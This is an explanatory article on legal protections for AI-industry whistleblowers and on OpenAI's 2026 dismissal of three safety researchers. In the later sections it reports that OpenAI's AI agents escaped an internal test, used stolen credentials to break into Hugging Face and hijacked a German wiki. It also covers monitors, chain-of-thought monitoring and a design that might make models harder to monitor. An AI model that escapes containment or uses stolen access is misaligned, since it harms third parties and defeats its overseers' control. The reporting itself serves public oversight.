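The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires every member country to protect people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety and data protection. From August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. Each country writes its own detailed rules and penalties.

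The directive suits people with partial knowledge of a customer better than the American laws do. It covers "reasonable suspicions" about breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen, either in the worker's own organization or in another she has been in contact with through her work. A contractor's employee in Dublin could therefore report an AI company's customer if she had been in contact with that customer through her job.

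It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. California does not protect them, and LawAI thinks this could discourage reports because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

A worker can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. She can go public if she has first reported to an authority and it has not acted in time, if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. The "right to warn" letter called for a similar last resort.

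However, the directive covers breaches of law, not dangers that are legal. It does not override national rules on classified information, and the AI Act does not apply to systems that are only for military, defense or national security purposes. European staff who worry about a military customer may have no more protection than Americans.

### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would give AI workers the same basic rights in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It was referred to a committee the same day, and a year later BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, still listed the referral as the bill's latest action.

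Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of the protections. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December, and none of these proposals had become law.

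The bill would protect employees who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature because employees would not have to identify a broken law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It is unclear whether an employee who had warned a government agency about that risk beforehand would have been protected.

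The bill mentions the "use" of AI as well as its development, and does not require the employer to be the one who broke the law, so an engineer could report a customer. She could take her report to any member of Congress. Her employment contract could not force her into private arbitration, and if the Labor Department did not decide her case within 180 days, she could sue and ask for a jury.

It protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, so it would not help someone who gave classified information to an official without clearance. It also does not cover breaches of state law unless they create one of the listed dangers. This leaves a gap for anyone worried about surveillance, because many privacy and policing rules are state laws.

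### What 30 whistleblowers knew

Legal protection has limited value if people with useful information never come forward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what led whistleblowers to do so. Beri and Baker randomly sampled 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support group. The cases spanned 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. For each case, they used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 pieces of information.

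At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers in the study seemed to have a moral motive, though often not the only one. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27 percent had some financial incentive. At least 57 percent suffered retaliation, or 67 percent if all the unclear cases are counted. Between 20 and 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organization, but at least 83 percent made their last report to an outsider. Frutiger and Bühler of Crypto AG also reported internally first and to outsiders later.

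At least 90 percent had what Beri and Baker call "complete" knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning they knew its general scope and nature, such as the existence of a mass fraud, but not necessarily the exact sum. This seems discouraging for an AI employee who knows only a customer's name or a list of features.

But the sample can't show that people need such knowledge to succeed, because it includes only famous cases in which the report had an effect. Neither list would include someone who noticed one suspicious fact and kept quiet, or someone whose vague report an inspector ignored. Some of the 30 may have known only part of the story at first and learned the rest before reporting. To find out how much knowledge matters, a researcher would need to compare these 30 with people who knew less and people who failed.

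The same bias affects the other results. Journalists may prefer stories about principled people mistreated by their employers, which would inflate the figures for both moral motives and retaliation. Beri and Baker tried to limit the bias in the figure for moral motives by comparing whistleblowers with colleagues who stayed silent, and they cited a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers that also found strong moral motives. With only 30 cases, though, the percentages are rough even for famous whistleblowers.

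Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does (10 to 30 percent). The federal bill has no such reward. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent share would be at most $300,000 per violation. Daniel Kokotajlo thought he was giving up more than five times that amount when he refused OpenAI's exit agreement. Rewards from penalties this small might persuade a few undecided people, but they would not make up for a lost career.

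### Reasonable belief with one fragment

Most of these laws require a reasonable belief or reasonable cause. Under comparable federal laws, an employee has to show that she really believed what she reported, and that a reasonable person with her training and information could have believed it. Partial knowledge therefore doesn't by itself disqualify her. A court should judge her belief by what she knew at the time, rather than by what her company's lawyers knew.

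An employee who sees only part of what a customer is doing still needs to connect it to a particular violation or danger. "This customer asked us to delete records that the law requires it to keep" describes a possible violation, even if she has never seen the customer's files, while "This customer makes me uneasy" describes no violation or danger. An engineer can recognize a suspicious request that a layperson would miss, but a court may also expect her to know when such a request has an ordinary purpose.

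An employee who has only one piece of the evidence will find it especially hard to qualify for protection under SB 53, because she needs reasonable cause to believe both that a danger exists and that it is large enough for the law to cover. A safety researcher might see a model give alarming advice about viruses but not know whether other safeguards would stop a real attacker, or how many people an attack would hurt.

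Good faith is an easier standard to meet than reasonable belief because it requires only that the employee be honest. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes the federal bill as requiring good faith, but the bill's wording is "reasonably believes." The difference matters in California, where a covered employee can use the anonymous channel with only a good-faith suspicion. LawAI warns that if her company then identifies and fires her, she has no claim under SB 53's retaliation rule unless she also had reasonable cause.

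She could look for more evidence to strengthen her case, but that also has risks. Google fired employees in 2019 after accusing them of searching for information outside their jobs. Asking a manager is safer than opening restricted files, but the laws mostly protect people who disclose something, and a question may not count as a disclosure.

Beri and Baker suggest that a government whistleblower office could include advisers who help people decide whether they have reasonable cause. This would be particularly useful to AI staff, because an adviser who hears from several of them might recognize that the pieces of information they each hold are related. The office would need enough advisers to do this. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024 and, according to critics whom Beri and Baker cite, had only 30 to 50 employees to sort through them.

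### A model trainer suspects a customer

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco trains image-recognition models for a large AI company. A reseller sends her team feature requests from an unnamed customer. The customer wants software that collects faces from social media and street cameras, identifies the people, and matches them with months of phone location records. The test footage shows protests in California. She suspects that a police force is tracking protesters illegally.

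The requests alone don't establish much. Police can lawfully use location records if they have a warrant, for instance to find someone who set a building on fire during a protest. Then the team receives a new request, to remove the box where an officer enters a warrant number.

California law generally requires police to get a warrant before they make a phone company hand over location records, so the new request connects her suspicion to a particular law. The police might be recording warrants in another system, but she does not have to rule out every innocent explanation. She can now plausibly argue that she has reasonable cause under section 1102.5, and she could report to the attorney general or her company's lawyers. Her main difficulty is that the customer may not have used the new feature yet, so a court could decide that her information did not disclose a violation.

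SB 53's own protections probably would not help her. Training models does not clearly make her responsible for critical safety incidents, and tracking protesters is not among the three kinds of model behavior that can create a catastrophic risk under the law. If the customer were a federal agency acting lawfully, the exclusion would rule out a catastrophic risk anyway. She might not be able to use the anonymous channel either.

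If she worked in her company's New York or Chicago office, the general whistleblower laws there would concern the employer's own activities, so she would have to argue that her company was knowingly helping to break the law. She could instead report a danger to public health or safety, but a court might not consider a loss of privacy a danger to either.

She would be in the strongest position if she worked in Paris and the footage came from Lyon. The AI Act bans the sale of systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras. The first set of requests might then be enough, even without the one about warrants, because her own company would break the law by selling the product. But if the product were only for national security, the AI Act would not apply.

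The federal bill would help her in California if police were breaking federal law. It would protect her if she took her concern to a member of Congress, even if she were a contractor. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But if the police had bought the records from a data broker, it would be much less clear that they had broken the law. She would then have to show a danger to public safety, public health or national security, and none of these obviously includes the freedom to attend a protest without the police keeping a record of it.

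Whichever law applies, she can ask the policy team who the customer is and why it wants the warrant box removed. If they tell her that officers enter the warrant number in another system, she may have no violation to report. If they tell her that the customer doesn't get warrants, she has much more to report than a request to remove a box.

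## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Two of them say the company objected to how they had talked to private safety groups. The firings drew attention to a gap in American whistleblower laws, which list who may receive a protected report and do not include these groups.

The firings followed a series of break-ins by OpenAI's AI agents. The best-known one began in an internal test rather than with a customer, so neither customer confidentiality nor military secrecy kept OpenAI's staff from knowing about it.

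### Two employees' warnings about monitoring

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI was slow to disclose some other incidents. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), the company reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki but kept quiet until independent researchers revealed it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, access for six days. Critics said METR needed more time and access.

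Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The *New York Times* saw the messages, and The Straits Times also ran its article, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response, according to an extract in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

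The executives' reported answer was about the schedule and did not dispute the warning. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri later said the company took every security report seriously but recognized that it had to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* article.

OpenAI's own evidence supports the two employees. Its August report on the break-in described several warning signs that it had missed or failed to act on (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). In October, OpenAI replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Detection is easier in a replay because the engineers already know what happened, but the result suggests that the employees had pointed to a weakness OpenAI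 could have fixed.

The two employees stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they included any of the researchers whom OpenAI fired.

### What OpenAI and the researchers say

Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation, which Mikita Balesni also worked on. Both studied whether people can monitor what a model is doing by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Jasmine Wang, a program manager, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

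The *Wall Street Journal* reported their dismissals on October 1. OpenAI's one public explanation for all three is that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct.

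On October 8 the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Their account comes from that letter and their posts on X.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job," and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
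| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | His job was to arrange commitments between companies; senior leaders knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

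Wang's case, unlike the other two, did not involve outside groups. If her account is complete, it is hard to see why OpenAI fired her rather than fixing the email account. But OpenAI says the researchers have not told the whole story, and it has not said what is missing.

Korbak's case depends largely on how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time." Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had a firm general rule about secrets but no guidance on how much METR's main contact could tell METR. A dated copy of the policies would help settle this, but Korbak says the company gave him its reason only orally.

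The researchers also denied being the source for a September 1 article in *The Information* about a supposed new design that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. That is a plausible reason not to leak, though it doesn't prove they didn't. They had also heard a rumor that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

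### The checks of personal phones

OpenAI reportedly fired the three researchers after checking their personal phones. According to Constantin, the company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

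Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak. Many people use them for ordinary privacy, and OpenAI had itself invited Redwood to look at the Hugging Face break-in. However, once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained a secret.

OpenAI had reasons to worry about leaks. The design of an unreleased model is very valuable to a competitor, and *Free Press Journal* notes that the firings came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. That arrest may help explain why the company was so suspicious, but it is not evidence against the three researchers.

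An employer that checks an employee's phone for certain chats might also see that the employee has contacted a lawyer, a regulator or a member of Congress. Staff who expect such checks may avoid those conversations too, even though some are legally protected.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not publicly said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke or whether the disclosure did any damage. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. It is also unclear whether the chats with Greenblatt were part of the work for which OpenAI had given Redwood access.

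Some of this silence is reasonable. OpenAI could spread a secret further by describing it, and employers often avoid discussing why they fired particular people. But OpenAI could identify the rule without revealing the secret, and its remaining staff need to know the rule to follow it.

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on October 29. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why the company considered this grounds for firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including people who had spoken to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

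The deadline for OpenAI to answer the letter from members of Congress was November 13. As of early December, there seemed to be no public report of an answer, though OpenAI may have replied privately. Unlike a subpoena, such a letter does not require a company to respond.

According to the lawmakers, OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the two employees' warnings about monitoring, for which the lawmakers cited the *New York Times*. The employees' emails to their own executives were the kind of internal report that whistleblower laws can protect, but they apparently changed nothing. Talking to a newspaper, which had no such protection, got the warnings to Congress.

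### How whistleblower law applies to the firings

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, commented on the case before the researchers had given their side. In a post that Nolan quotes, he said that California protects whistleblowers who report internally or to the government or law enforcement, but does not protect disclosures to "private third parties or the press." He knew of no law that covered a disclosure to an outside safety organization. He added that this did not make the firings right, and that he would wait for more facts before judging them.

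He seems to be right about the law. METR and Redwood are private organizations, so California's rules would not protect even a well-founded warning to them. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect warnings to private groups either.

Korbak's main defense is that he was doing his job, not exposing wrongdoing, so it is not really a whistleblower's defense. If he was doing his job, the dismissal looks unfair, but American companies can usually fire people for unfair reasons that the law does not forbid.

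Balesni might have a somewhat better claim, because he says he discussed his work with board members and top executives. If he warned any of them about a catastrophic risk or a breach of OpenAI's published safety framework, California's SB 53 may protect what he said. But the letter describes an effort to agree on limits for the whole industry, not a report of a specific danger at OpenAI.

Wang reported internally that she had opened the wrong email. Her report concerned her own mistake and an IT failure, so it would be difficult to present as a report of lawbreaking or danger. None of the three can rely on the October 8 letter, because they sent it after OpenAI had fired them.

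A safety researcher with similar concerns would have had much stronger protection if she had taken them to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In the week of the firings, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. His office can demand records, which METR can't. But METR's staff test AI models professionally and might understand a technical warning much sooner.

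### Should reports to private safety groups have protection?

Bullock thinks they probably should not. He didn't explain why in his post, but there are good reasons for caution. A regulator is accountable to elected officials and usually has legal duties to protect confidential material. A private group may have no such accountability or duties. Anyone can start an AI safety organization, so a law that covered all of them could protect an employee who gave trade secrets to a friend who had started one.

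People in this field also change employers often. Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. An employee could tell an evaluator about a model's design in good faith, and the person who heard it might work for a competitor a year later.

Alex Turner, the former Google DeepMind researcher who testified in New York, is much more critical of OpenAI. He explains why in a *Fortune* article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Amber Scorah and Karl Koch, who help AI whistleblowers (Koch, 2026). They point out that on September 12 Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump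 called the accord "morally binding." OpenAI fired the researchers two days after that.

Turner, Scorah and Koch argue that under voluntary rules a company shares only what it wants to and hides the rest. They cite OpenAI's record. For instance, the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and outside investigators exposed at least one other incident. They conclude that the public should not have to take OpenAI's word about its agents or about why it fired the people who studied them.

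Their evidence on late disclosure is strong, and Altman has conceded that OpenAI was not as fast as it would have liked. They are less convincing when they suggest that OpenAI contradicted itself by promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for sharing it. A bank that gives auditors access to its records can still fire a clerk who texts them customers' files on his own initiative. Their argument depends on whether Korbak and Balesni went beyond what OpenAI had authorized, and the public doesn't have the evidence to decide that.

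But the comparison with a bank also helps their case. The law generally requires a large bank to have an audit, so the bank can't end the audit if the auditors hear something embarrassing. OpenAI invited METR voluntarily, decided how long it could stay, and then decided whether its own employee had told METR too much.

Bullock's view is compatible with much of this. Someone can believe that neither an employee nor the company should decide alone which private group to trust with the company's secrets. A legislature could name or license particular evaluators and protect only reports made to them.

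### Would formal access for evaluators solve the problem?

OpenAI said on October 9 that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors. In September, Anthropic had also said it would let evaluators such as METR check its safety practices. The fired researchers want OpenAI to keep its promise of permanent access and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside groups.

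Formal access for evaluators could make employees' partial knowledge much more useful. An employee who knew that a test had weak monitoring could tell an evaluator where to look, without copying a document or explaining a secret design. The evaluator could then ask for the logs and talk to the team. If METR had already had this access when the two employees sent their emails, the employees could have taken the same warning to someone who had no release date to meet.

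But access alone doesn't protect the employee who makes the suggestion. That protection would depend largely on the contract, which should cover at least the following points.

- **Who may talk.** Any employee may raise a safety concern with the evaluator's named staff without asking a manager, and the company promises in writing not to retaliate. Employees need to be able to enforce that promise themselves.
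- **What they may say.** The contract should list the few things, such as detailed model designs, that need separate permission. Everything else relevant to safety is allowed.
- **Where the messages go.** The evaluator keeps a secure record that the company cannot search. Nobody then has to use disappearing messages, and an independent person can check the record if the company alleges a leak.
- **What the evaluator may publish.** The company can remove trade secrets from a report but not conclusions it dislikes. It has a fixed time to respond before publication.
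- **How the arrangement ends.** The company can't cancel early because of a finding, and has to tell a regulator if it does not renew.

A company might object that the second point lets too many people discuss sensitive matters. It could limit the risk by requiring the evaluator's staff to keep these matters confidential and to wait before joining a competitor. The waiting period would make hiring harder for small nonprofits, which already struggle to recruit people who could earn far more at an AI company.

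These terms would have helped Korbak most, because he could have pointed to a written rule when OpenAI objected to his conversations with METR. They would have helped Balesni only partly, because some of his work involved agreements between competing companies, and an evaluator's contract with OpenAI would not normally cover what he told people elsewhere. They would not have affected Wang's dispute, because it was about an email account.

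Outside evaluators also need protection. SB 53 does not cover them, so a METR researcher who reported a danger at OpenAI to the attorney general could not rely on its protections. A new law could cover outside evaluators and add approved ones to the list of people employees may report to. Without such a law, a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign.

Even a well-written contract might do little about harms caused by customers, because an evaluator with the same access as an employee faces the same limits. The evaluator can't read prompts that the company never stored, or see into a classified network unless the government allows it. An engineer who suspects that a foreign ministry is misusing a model would need an evaluator who can see contracts, billing records and sales emails, as reviewers could in Microsoft's second review. METR and similar groups mostly test what models can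 do, so they might have to hire people who can interpret these records.
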